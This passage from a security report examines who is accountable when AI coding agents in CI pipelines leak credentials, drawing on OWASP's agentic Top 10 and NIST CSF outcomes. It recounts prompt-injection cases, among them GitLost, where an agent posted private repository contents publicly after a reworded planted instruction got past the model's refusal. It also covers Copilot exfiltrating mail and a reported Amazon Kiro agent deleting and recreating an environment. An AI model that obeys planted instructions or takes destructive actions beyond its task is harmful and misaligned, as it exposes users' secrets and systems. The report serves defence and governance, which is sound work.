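| Novee on Gemini CLI | The software trusted project folders automatically in pipelines | Google, then each team through its settings | Repaired by 24 April 2026 | An advisory, then CVE-2026-12537 two months later |
| Novee on Codex | One stage could write instructions for another with more access | OpenAI for its repository, other teams for theirs | Repaired by August 2026 | Documentation, but no CVE |

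## Which decisions belong to the team that designs the workflow?

The team that designs the workflow chooses whose bug reports an agent reads and which of the project's keys are on the runner, usually long before any attacker appears. Vendors can repair their software and change its defaults, but they don't make these choices. In the labelling example, the maintainers left a publishing token where the agent could reach it.

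### The argument for holding the team accountable

NHIMG bases its view on three decisions the team makes: whether the agent may run and use tools, which secrets it can reach, and whether one privilege can lead to another. In NHIMG's example, a pipeline gives an agent a long-lived key, lets it read a deployment token, and accepts that token for pushing code. An agent that leaks the token or pushes code with it has stayed within the limits the team set, so NHIMG counts the incident as a failure of the team's controls.

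The third decision is the easiest to miss because each permission can look reasonable on its own. An agent that helps with deployments may need a deployment token, and a release job may need to push code, but using one token for both is dangerous.

The argument is strong because only the team knows what the job is for. GitHub can't detect that a labelling job doesn't need a publishing token, since a workflow file can name any secret the project has stored. But the argument depends on the team having understood what access it was granting and controlled the result, which isn't always true.

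### Defaults, hidden flaws and shared accounts

A team that keeps a vendor's default has still decided to run the product, and should check that the default suits its project. If the vendor described the default wrongly, as Anthropic did with its check on GitHub Apps, the team relied on false information and the vendor is mainly responsible.

Many add-ons don't check who may start the agent, so the team has to write its own check. An instruction telling the agent to ignore planted commands is not a substitute. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* doesn't count such an instruction as a check, because the agent reads it together with the attacker's text.

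NHIMG's argument is weakest when the team couldn't have seen the flaw, as with the file-reading tool in Claude Code's GitHub action. Anthropic was responsible for that flaw, but each team was responsible for how much an attacker could gain from it, because the team chose which key to give the workflow. Microsoft advises teams to use a separate key for each workflow, give it the minimum permissions and watch for unusual use. A team that followed this advice might have lost only a key with a small budget, while a team that reused its company's main key could have lost much more.

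Shared service accounts cause a different problem. Suppose a company's documentation and release teams use the same account. The account can only read code when the documentation team connects it to an agent that reads public bug reports. A month later, the release team gives the account code-push access for one of its own jobs. The agent can now push code, although nobody decided that it should and the documentation team's workflow file hasn't changed.

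NHIMG accepts that accountability becomes fragmented in such cases unless the account has a named owner and clear rules for issuing secrets, keeping logs and responding to incidents. One team made a mistake by connecting a shared account to strangers' text, and the other by widening the account's access without asking who else used it. But their employer let the account exist without an owner, so no one was responsible for noticing the combined risk. Sharing the account also makes a leak harder to stop, because cancelling its credential would halt both teams' work.

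### What the team can control

The team can limit who may start the agent, either by allowing only people with write access or by requiring a maintainer to approve each run. Either works well for an agent that fixes code on request. A labelling agent has to read strangers' reports, though, so its team needs to rely more on other controls.

One decision for the team that designs the workflow is to keep the permissions for reading, deploying and pushing code separate, so that an agent's credential for reading code can't also be used to change or release it. NHIMG also recommends issuing new credentials for each job and revoking them when the job ends. Long-lived secrets often still work after people have forgotten what they were for. GitGuardian (2026) reports that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

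A short-lived credential can still do harm while the job runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For some actions, a person can decide whether the agent should proceed. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that an agent may analyse test results but shouldn't make the final decision to deploy without human approval. Approval slows releases, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a package.

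Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. NHIMG's *Who owns risk when an AI agent causes production impact?* recommends naming a business owner, who approves what the agent may do and accepts the remaining risk, and a technical owner, who can revoke its tokens, disable its tools and undo its changes. NHIMG's test is whether the organisation can say who approved the agent's scope, who can stop it and who can restore the service. If no named person can stop the agent and restore the service, NHIMG considers the responsibility nominal.

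The payroll company in the earlier example might have failed this test when its engineer changed jobs. A volunteer who runs a small project alone fills both owner roles, but the agent may keep running while the volunteer is on holiday.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Teams can check a design quickly with a rule that Meta published on 31 October 2025. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

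- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check, unless the work can continue in a new session with an empty context.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message and follows its instruction to forward the user's private mail. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders (leaving B and C), or work without access to real private data (leaving A and C). It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or only after the user has checked the draft (leaving A and B).

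The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but property C extends his third condition, sending data out, to include changing things. The rule therefore also covers an agent that pushes harmful code without revealing any secret. Microsoft recommends applying the rule to AI workflows on GitHub.

A company's internal coding agent can often meet the rule by giving up A, which means reading only material from authors the company trusts. Meta describes an agent that does this while working on production systems and making changes to them. A public project can't give up A if it wants an agent to handle bug reports from strangers.

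Meta also notes that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't suit some background processes because stopping for approval would disrupt them. Many pipelines are processes of this kind. The rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### An outage at Amazon

An incident at Amazon illustrates this last limit, because an agent apparently did damage without an attacker. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro coding agent was involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in mid-December 2025. TechTarget quotes an anonymous source who told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Another source called the outages "entirely foreseeable" and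 said engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

Amazon disputed the report. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and denied that a second incident had affected its cloud services.

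Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the agent deleted the environment, it could do so only because someone had given it a role with that power, and a careless engineer with the same role could have deleted it too. But the agent's choice would also be a cause, and the access controls don't explain that choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits from an explanation that clears the agent, though it does admit a fault in its own controls. "User error" also leaves open whether the mistake was made by the engineers who ran the agent or by whoever configured the role.

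Although no credential leaked in this case, Amazon's response is relevant to the workflow team's responsibilities. Among other safeguards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, a control over people and permissions that doesn't depend on a better model.

### Redesigning the labelling workflow

The original labelling agent has all three of Meta's properties, but its maintainers can fix this by splitting the work into two jobs.

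In the first job, the agent reads the issue and proposes a label. The job has a read-only repository token and no longer has the publishing token. The maintainers also block web requests to every address except the model's. They keep the model key in a separate program, like the vault described earlier, which adds the key to requests sent to the model.

The second job runs a short script, with no model. The script rejects any proposed label that doesn't exactly match one on a fixed list, and applies a matching label with a token that has write access to issues. It takes the issue's number from GitHub rather than from the agent's answer, so a stranger can't use the agent to relabel someone else's report.

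Each change removes some of the nine leak paths:

| Step | Credentials worth stealing | Channels for leaking them | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 3 | 3 (comments, log, web requests) | 9 |
| Remove the publishing token | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Make the agent's repository token read-only | 1 | 2 (log, web requests) | 2 |
| Block web requests to other addresses | 1 | 1 (log) | 1 |
| Move the model key out of the agent's reach | 0 | 1 | 0 |

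The change in the third row removes both a credential and a channel. A read-only token can't post comments, and it is hardly worth stealing because anyone can already read a public repository. If the repository were private, the token would still be valuable, and the last row would show one path instead of none.

Checking the agent's answer in the second job matters as much as separating the jobs, and the published simplified version of OpenAI's two-job workflow has no such check. If the second job accepts only answers from a fixed list, the agent's answer can carry too little information to leak a key.

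A stranger can still cause an issue to be labelled wrongly. This is usually a nuisance, but some projects use labels to start other work. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a workflow from the project kubestellar/console in which an agent labels issues as accepted for work. The maintainers of the code library should leave any such label off their list. They should also keep the labelling job from sharing a cache with the release workflow, since an attacker used a shared cache in the Clinejection case.

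Strangers can also run up the maintainers' model bill by opening many issues, unless the maintainers set a spending limit. The redesign adds work for the maintainers, who must look after two jobs and a key-holding program and update the list whenever they add a label. The agent also loses the useful ability to ask whoever filed a vague report for more detail.

### GitHub's version of the design

Teams don't have to build all this themselves. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview on 11 June 2026, has a similar structure. A team writes a text file with settings at the top and plain-language instructions below, and GitHub's software turns it into an ordinary Actions workflow. The *GH-AWTrace* (2026) dataset contains 25,014 of these workflows from 5,051 repositories, with records of more than 4.1 million runs.

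GitHub says in *Under the hood* (2026) that it designed the system assuming an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only permissions, and a firewall limits which addresses it can contact. Separate containers hold the model key and the credentials for other tools. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the runner, so as a trade-off, GitHub lets the agent see most of the runner's files but hides selected folders and prevents changes to the rest.

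The agent can only propose changes. After it finishes, fixed checks confirm that the team allowed that kind of change, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove recognisable secrets. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second AI agent then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it approves the change, a separate job applies it with only the permissions needed. The second agent could also be misled, especially because it uses the same AI engine by default, but it has no write access and can only pass or block the proposal.

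Since June, teams have also been able to run these workflows with GitHub's built-in token instead of storing a long-lived personal token (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026).

Teams still write the instructions and choose the settings. Khelifi and colleagues labelled the instructions in a sample of these files and found that only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt injection. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they didn't examine the settings, and written warnings are a weak defence anyway. More important for accountability, 108 of the 365 projects they identified (29.6%) used at least one workflow whose source file was in another repository. Those projects run someone else's instructions with their own credentials, so their teams should read the instructions first. The median file has about 557 words, which takes a few minutes to read. One reading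 isn't enough, though, because 78.2% of the files with a long enough history were still being updated in their fourth month.

GitHub also states that the layer that stages and checks an agent's changes doesn't protect against permissions that someone has allocated wrongly.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs showed the consequences of such a mistake in a finding it called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's text and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

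In a public repository, Noma opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. A GitHub AI agent followed the instructions in the issue, read a file in a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model had refused the planted instruction but accepted it after a small change in wording. Noma used its own repositories, so no real organisation lost anything.

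The agent used access it legitimately had and posted a comment, a kind of output the team had allowed. Nobody stole a credential, and GitHub's checks for leaked tokens would probably not have helped, because text from a private file doesn't look like a token.

The workflow broke the Rule of Two, and the team could have fixed it by removing any one of the three properties. It could have limited the agent to the current repository, had a person check each comment, or accepted issues only from colleagues. The team had also created the risk by deliberately giving the agent access to other private repositories. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and that a team has to supply an additional credential to extend that access.

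But once a team supplies that credential, GitHub's much looser default lets the agent read every repository the credential covers unless the team sets a narrower limit. GitHub's setup instructions also offer "All repositories" as an option when the team creates the credential. A team that wants its agent to read one private repository could easily give it access to all of them.

Both sides could have known about the danger. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described the same pattern in 2025, when researchers used a public issue to get private information through GitHub's official tool for connecting agents to its platform. In March 2026, GitHub promised to add controls "in the coming months" based on whether a repository is public or private. Its documentation now describes a filter that applies automatically in public repositories and sets how trustworthy content must be before an agent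 can read it. Neither InfoQ nor Expert Insights says whether this filter was active in Noma's test.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix. Noma instead proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the article appeared. GitHub's guidance on working across repositories advises teams to limit tokens to the repositories they need, but it doesn't describe this danger.

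The team is more responsible for GitLost than GitHub is, because it gave private access to an agent that read strangers' text and replied in public. GitHub is responsible for the default that lets an agent with one extra credential reach everything that credential covers, and for not providing a warning. It could change the default so that teams must name each private repository an agent may read. This would break some existing workflows until their owners updated them, as happened when Google stopped Gemini CLI from trusting project folders automatically.

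## Which duties do OWASP and NIST set out, and for whom?

In the GitLost case, a team gave an agent too much access, and GitHub's default widened it. Industry guides to preventing such mistakes, including NHIMG's, often refer to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0. The OWASP list ranks the main security risks of AI agents and suggests mitigations. The NIST framework lists the results that an organisation's security work should achieve. Both are voluntary, and neither assigns legal fault for a leak, although a court might consider them as evidence of reasonable care.

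### A list of risks and a list of outcomes

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, after more than 100 experts had worked on it. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name reviewers from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, so some companies that sell agents helped to check the list. OWASP (2025) says the list is for "builders, defenders, and decision-makers", which could mean almost any of the parties in a pipeline. Each entry describes something that can go wrong, but often does not make clear which of those readers should prevent it.

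According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2025 report on agent security described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every entry in the Top 10.

NIST (2024) wrote the CSF for organisations of any size and in any sector. It contains 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome has a code that includes its function and category. PR.AA-05, for example, is in the identity and access category (AA) of Protect (PR). NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe how to achieve an outcome, so a payroll company and a volunteer maintainer can meet the same one in different ways.

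Most outcomes also don't name anyone responsible. For example, one outcome is "Incidents are contained", and each organisation has to decide who will contain them. This works well within one company but leaves a gap when a leak involves several. After a leak, Anthropic, GitHub and the payroll company could each apply the CSF with itself as "the organisation". Each could use it to find its own failures, but the CSF provides no way to divide the blame among them.

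### The OWASP entries that bear on leaks

Five of OWASP's ten entries directly concern leaked credentials. The original version of the labelling agent in the earlier example could run into all five.

| Entry | Risk | How it could happen to the labelling agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | A stranger's bug report sets the agent looking for credentials instead of choosing a label |
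| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The agent posts a token in a comment, which it has permission to write |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent has, or inherits, more authority than it should | The agent can reach a publishing token that labelling doesn't require |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component from elsewhere changes what the agent does | An attacker alters an add-on that the workflow calls |
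| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted material stays in storage and influences later tasks | A stranger's text ends up in notes that the agent rereads on every run |

A single leak usually involves more than one entry. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates ASI01 with an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the conversation, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot gets the messages through the recipient's own permissions, so ASI03's questions about borrowed authority also apply.

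The attack in his example for ASI02 is harder to detect. An agent has one tool that deletes old records and another that sends email. An attacker's request leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them, and email a summary containing their data to an outsider. The agent has permission for every step, so a team that checks only for forbidden actions would find nothing wrong.

With ASI04, the team may have made no mistake in its own workflow. Help Net Security describes a harmful version of LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. That version was on PyPI for three hours in March 2026, and users downloaded it almost 47,000 times. A team that had pinned an earlier version would not have received it.

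ASI06 covers harmful material getting into an agent's memory, not passwords that remain there. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker planting text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, where it can still affect answers weeks later. He uses ASI03 for credentials that agents pick up from context or memory and reuse. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* likewise lists cached credentials that are misused in later sessions. A team worried about keys in its `CLAUDE.md` file should therefore start with ASI03.

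Leaks without an attacker fit the list less well. The agents in the PixelLeak case published screenshots because reviewers needed to see them. ASI02 is probably the closest entry, since Sotiropoulos mentions ambiguous content as well as planted instructions. Claude Code's approval file is even harder to place, because the agent did nothing unusual and the software around it saved the password. A team that used the ten entries as its only checklist could easily miss that file.

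### A GitHub token in the wrong agent

Sotiropoulos explains ASI03 with an example. A coding assistant has a powerful GitHub token, which it needs to manage a repository's settings. A second agent coordinates work between agents and is supposed to have far fewer privileges. When the assistant hands this agent a task, it passes the token along too. An attacker then sends a crafted request to the second agent, which uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

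Somebody could have stopped this at each step:

| Step | What could have stopped it | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant holds a powerful token | A narrower token, or one that the assistant receives only while changing settings | Workflow team |
| The token passes to the second agent | Software that hands over the task without the credential | Tool vendor, or the team if it built the handover |
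| The attacker reaches the second agent | A limit on who can send it requests | Workflow team |
| GitHub accepts the token from the second agent | A token that works only for the workflow it was meant for | Hosting platform, if it offers such tokens, and the team that chooses them |
| The repository becomes public or disappears | A person's approval for changes of this kind | Workflow team |

The second row matters most for accountability. A team could set both agents' permissions correctly and still have this problem if the vendor's software copies the first agent's entire context to the second. If the team wrote the handover itself, no vendor shares the responsibility.

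The labelling agent's repository token could leak through comments, the log and web requests. If the token also reached a second agent with the same three channels, it could leak through six, even though neither agent's settings had changed. This extra risk is easy to underestimate because nobody would have decided to give the second agent the token.

Sotiropoulos recommends tying tokens to a particular workflow and rechecking the agent's authority as it works. GitHub's built-in token already works roughly this way, but an extra credential that a team supplies for wider access, as in GitLost, may not have the same limits.

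The example also shows why agents need their own identities. According to Snyk's *Identity and privilege abuse*, agents often lack an identity that anyone can manage separately. If both agents use the assistant's token, GitHub's records may attribute the deletion to the assistant, and the team could spend hours investigating the wrong agent.

### Least agency

OWASP's guidance also includes a principle called "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency limits what an agent can decide to do without anyone checking, unlike least privilege, which limits what the agent can reach.

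The redesigned labelling workflow applies least privilege by giving the agent a read-only token, and least agency by having a short script apply the label instead of the agent. An agent can comply with least privilege and still break least agency. For example, an agent that publishes releases needs a publishing token, but it doesn't need to decide by itself when a release is ready.

Least agency also means asking whether a job needs an agent at all. ThreatLocker, a security company, explains OWASP's term as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, especially where it adds no value. Many labelling jobs need only one answer from a model without tools, and some need only a few keyword rules. Without an agent, the maintainers would lose a tool that can investigate a bug or ask for details. That may be a real loss for a busy project, but it would hardly affect plain labelling.

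Vendors have begun to endorse least agency. ThreatLocker reports that Anthropic adopted it in May 2026, in a guide to securing agents. Users can reasonably expect a company that recommends the principle to apply it to its own defaults. In Wiz's comparison, described earlier, Anthropic's GitHub action could push code by default, which most reviewing or labelling jobs don't need.

### Roles and suppliers in the CSF

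NIST's outcomes on roles are in the category GV.RR. GV.RR-01 makes an organisation's leadership "responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk", and it is the only one of NIST's 106 outcomes that uses the word "accountable". Under GV.RR-02, the organisation establishes roles and authorities, makes sure people understand them, and enforces them. GV.RR-03 calls for adequate resources, so the manager in the earlier example who left no time for a security review fell short of it, whatever mistakes the engineer then made.

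NHIMG's *Who is accountable when an agentic system accesses credentials* similarly holds the organisation that operates the agent accountable. It recommends separate owners for the agent's purpose, its credentials, its monitoring and the system it runs on. In the article discussed earlier, NHIMG instead named the team that designed the workflow permissions. Holding the organisation accountable is better, because a workflow team can't give itself more staff or a later deadline.

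An organisation can't appoint an owner for an agent it doesn't know about. Keren Katz, who co-led the OWASP list and manages AI security at Tenable, warns in an OWASP press release (2025) that companies often don't realise agents are running on their systems. An organisation therefore has to meet the CSF's inventory outcomes, such as ID.AM-02 for software and services, before the outcomes on roles.

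NHIMG reasons that the model, the software around it, the credentials and the approvals are all part of the organisation's "control environment". That is true of the credentials and approvals. But a company that buys an agent didn't train the model and can't repair the vendor's software. The CSF deals with this through its outcomes on suppliers, GV.SC:

- Under GV.SC-02, the organisation agrees security roles with its suppliers, customers and partners.
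- Under GV.SC-05, it puts security requirements into contracts.
- Under GV.SC-07, it assesses and monitors the risks from each supplier for as long as the relationship lasts.
- Under GV.SC-08, it includes the relevant suppliers in planning for incidents.

The payroll company's suppliers would include Anthropic, GitHub and the developers of any add-ons in its workflows. The company could ask Anthropic how customers will learn of flaws in Claude Code, and decide in advance whom to contact if a key leaks. A large customer might get these arrangements written into a contract, but a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. A volunteer who wrote an add-on may have no contract with anyone.

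Customers depend on their suppliers to disclose flaws. None of the three vendors in the Comment and Control case issued a CVE or an advisory, so a customer could have followed GV.SC-07 carefully and still not known about the flaws. A related outcome, ID.RA-08, calls for processes to receive, analyse and respond to vulnerability reports. Anthropic's public bug tracker automatically closed reports of passwords in the approval file, which raises the question of whether the company met this outcome.

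### Access, logs and what follows a leak

The access category, PR.AA, covers much of what a workflow team does. Under PR.AA-01, the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. Under PR.AA-05, it should define permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them, using least privilege and "separation of duties", which means that no one person or program controls a whole sensitive process. The redesigned labelling workflow separates duties through its two jobs.

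The review required by PR.AA-05 matters because an account's permissions can change after an agent is set up. In the earlier example of a shared service account, the documentation team's agent gained code-push access because the release team later widened the account. A check only at setup would have missed that, but a review each month, or whenever someone changes the account, could have found it.

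PR.PS-04 calls for log records that can be used for continuous monitoring. NIST's examples, reproduced in csf.tools' *PR.PS-04*, include having all operating systems, applications and services produce logs. A team that follows this literally could copy its secrets into the logs, because the output of an agent's commands may contain a key. The team should record that the agent used the key but remove the key itself.

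The monitoring category, DE.CM, covers several places where an agent's leak might show up. DE.CM-09 includes the environments where programs run, so a team could watch the runner under it. DE.CM-06 covers the services of outside providers, and DE.CM-03 covers staff activity and technology use. DE.CM-03 would have been the most useful of the three in the PixelLeak case, because most of the repositories were under employees' own usernames.

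NIST divides the work after an incident between Respond and Recover:

| Outcome | What it would mean after the labelling agent leaked its publishing token |
|---|---|
| RS.MA-01: carry out the response plan with the relevant third parties | The maintainers contact the package registry, and the tool vendor if its software may be at fault |
| RS.AN-03: find out what happened and its root cause | They establish how the token got onto the runner and how it got out |
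| RS.CO-02: notify the people concerned | They warn the library's users |
| RS.MI-01 and RS.MI-02: contain the incident and remove its cause | They cancel the token and remove it from the workflow |
| RC.RP-05: check restored systems and confirm normal operation | They confirm that nobody has altered the library before releasing again |

### The draft profile for AI

The CSF appeared in February 2024 and doesn't mention agents in its outcomes. NIST is therefore writing a "profile", which applies the CSF to a particular field. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; IR 8596) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An agent that leaks a key falls mainly under the first.

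The draft has no separate section on agents. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it, and many people wanted more about agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public meeting on 5 May, accepts that the Profile needs revision and sets out three options:

| Option | Change | NIST's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a separate section on agents | Could be harder to apply together with the rest of the Profile |
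| 2 | Add agents throughout, under every outcome | Would give agents too much emphasis compared with other AI |
| 3 | Add agents only under the outcomes they affect most | Preferred |

NIST's preference makes sense for a company that already organises its security around the CSF. The people who set up a labelling agent might find a separate section easier, because Option 3 would spread the relevant advice across many outcomes. NIST's idea of offering the Profile in formats suited to different roles might solve this.

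The essay also lists examples of what NIST might add, several of which address failures described earlier. Under Protect, it suggests keeping secrets out of prompts, code and unsecured configuration, and removing them from outputs and logs. Claude Code's approval file would not meet that suggestion. Under Identify, it suggests giving each agent a unique identity and no shared credentials, which would have prevented the documentation and release teams' confusion.

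Other suggestions concern human oversight. An organisation would decide in advance which irreversible or high-risk actions need human review, and periodically check each agent's permissions. After an incident, it would issue new credentials and test that its repairs worked before letting the agent act on its own again. These suggestions are still topics for discussion, so a team can follow them as good advice but shouldn't describe them as NIST requirements.

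The meeting's second topic was "zero trust", a security approach that trusts no user, device, model or agent by default and keeps checking what each is doing. NIST also prefers to add advice on this topic under selected outcomes. The Profile could draw on NIST's publications on zero trust.

NIST planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. Citations of the Profile should give the version, since the December 2025 text predates all the changes that NIST discussed in May. Megas and colleagues also mention a separate NIST project to adapt its detailed catalogue of security controls to AI systems, which may be more useful to an engineer than a list of outcomes.

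### Wrong codes

Companies often publish tables that match OWASP's risks to NIST's outcomes, and some contain errors. For example, NHIMG cites "PR.AC-1" under CSF 2.0, but that code comes from version 1.1. NIST withdrew the PR.AC category and moved its content to PR.AA, which another NHIMG page cites correctly.

The advice behind an old code may still be sound. The error matters more in a contract or an audit, where two parties could disagree about which outcome a supplier had promised to meet. NIST's list shows where the old outcomes went:

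| Code in CSF 1.1 | Subject | Code in CSF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AC-1 | Identities and credentials | PR.AA-01 and PR.AA-05 |
| PR.AC-4 | Access permissions | PR.AA-05 |
| PR.PT-1 | Log records | PR.PS-04 |
| ID.SC-3 | Supplier contracts | GV.SC-05 |
| RS.RP-1 | Carrying out the response plan | RS.MA-01 |

NHIMG treats "excessive agency" as an issue from OWASP's agentic list, but no entry there has that name. The name comes from OWASP's separate list of risks for language-model applications, where its code was LLM06:2025. The year in the code matters because OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition with updated rankings.

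OWASP hasn't always used consistent names either. Its launch post calls ASI01 "Agent Goal Hijack", while its press release calls it "Agent Behavior Hijacking". An overview in Sotiropoulos's slides, marked as a release candidate, calls ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection" instead of "Memory & Context Poisoning". Citing the code and the published title together avoids most of this confusion.

### Who can perform each duty

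In January 2026, Sotiropoulos said OWASP planned to map its agentic list to the CSF. In September, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) linked 51 risks from four lists to 25 frameworks, including NIST's. Organisations can use it to find the controls for a risk, but someone must still have the power to apply them.

The table below adds that person or company. It pairs each duty with the nearest entry and outcome. These pairings are unofficial, and a dash means that no entry or outcome fits well.

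| Duty | OWASP entry | CSF outcome | Party able to perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who approves the agent's access and who can stop it | — | GV.RR-02 | Employing organisation |
| Provide time and staff for security reviews | — | GV.RR-03 | Employing organisation |
| Give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs | ASI03 | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-05 | Workflow team, if the hosting platform offers narrow enough credentials |
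| Stop credentials passing from one agent to another | ASI03 | PR.AA-05 | Tool vendor, and the workflow team for handovers it builds |
| Limit what a misled agent can do | ASI01, ASI02 | PR.AA-05, PR.PS-01 (managing configurations) | Tool vendor through its defaults, then the workflow team |
| Train the model to resist planted instructions | ASI01 | — | Model developer |
| Check add-ons before use and pin their versions | ASI04 | GV.SC-07, ID.RA-09 (checking that software is authentic) | Workflow team |
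| Control what enters the agent's memory | ASI06 | PR.DS-01 (protecting stored data) | Tool vendor, and anyone who approves a note |
| Keep secrets out of settings files and logs | ASI03 | PR.AA-01, PR.DS-01 | Tool vendor and workflow team |
| Record the agent's actions | ASI03 | PR.PS-04 | Tool vendor and hosting platform |
| Watch those records for misuse | ASI02, ASI03 | DE.CM-09 | Workflow team or the organisation's security staff |
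| Handle reports of flaws | — | ID.RA-08 | Tool vendor and hosting platform |
| Cancel a leaked credential and warn the people affected | ASI03 | RS.MI-01, RS.CO-02 | Organisation that holds the credential |
| Check for damage before restarting | — | RC.RP-05 | Workflow team |

The workflow team has more of these duties than anyone else, but it can carry out several of them only if a vendor or platform has carried out its own. For example, it can't watch records that the agent software never made. A volunteer who maintains a project alone would have both the organisation's and the team's duties, and would reasonably start with the agent's access and the ability to cancel its credentials.

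### The model developer's missing duties

The model developer appears in only one row, and the CSF has no matching outcome, because none deals with how easily a model follows a stranger's instructions or how often it gives away a password. A developer can still use the CSF to protect its own offices, servers and customer data. Training a model is also arguably a form of software development, which PR.PS-06 covers.

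OWASP comes closer, because a model that resists planted instructions would reduce the risk in ASI01. But the main mitigations Sotiropoulos lists, such as filtering inputs, restricting tools and isolating memory, apply to the system around the model, not to its training. Similarly, the additions NIST suggested in May would have an organisation send less data to a model and track where the model came from, but they wouldn't specify what the developer should disclose about it.

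This emphasis is justified because a rule requiring a perfectly resistant model would be impossible to meet. Such a rule might also lead teams to rely on the model and neglect the protections around it.

This doesn't explain why the developer should have no stated duty to inform its customers. Under GV.SC-07, an organisation assesses the risks of each supplier's product. The *CredLeakBench* results show that leak risk differs greatly between models. A payroll company can't measure that risk without a lot of work, but the developer could publish the figures for everyone. It could also warn customers when an update changes how the model handles credentials.

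The gap is smaller when one company trains the model and ships the agent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do both, so they have all the duties the table gives tool vendors, and customers can hold them to those duties even if nobody has written down what a model developer owes. The gap is larger when a tool vendor builds on another company's model. The vendor can restrict the agent's tools and isolate its memory, but it must rely on the developer to find out how often the model leaks credentials and to improve the model.

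## After a leak, who can say what happened and who must repair it?

An engineer at the payroll company gives a coding agent a personal GitHub token so that it can fix bugs overnight. At 2:14 one morning, while the engineer is asleep, the agent reads a bug report containing instructions planted by a stranger and pushes a change that puts a database password in a public repository. Because the agent used the engineer's token, GitHub's records show that the engineer pushed the change.

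The company's security staff would probably question the engineer first and then search the engineer's laptop for signs of a thief. These steps are sensible, but they would waste time while the password is public. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes a similar case in which a misled agent exports a customer list with an employee's token, and every system involved records an ordinary export by a real employee.

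### What a log has to record

A log needs six pieces of information to connect an action to a person. The table shows what the company would have in the engineer's case and what it would have if the agent had its own identity and the company kept full records.

| What to record | With the engineer's personal token | With a separate identity for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The engineer | The bug-fixing agent, in one particular session |
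| Who lent the authority | Nothing | The engineer |
| The instruction | Nothing | The engineer's request, and the bug report the agent read before acting |
| The tool call | A push to the repository | A push to the repository, linked to that session |
| The credential used | The engineer's personal token | A token issued for the session, listed by its number |
| The result | A new commit | A new commit |

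The instruction the agent followed matters most for accountability, because without it the company can't tell whether an engineer asked for something reckless or the engineer's agent obeyed a stranger. The company also needs the credential's number to know which credential to cancel, and the result of the agent's action to know what to undo.

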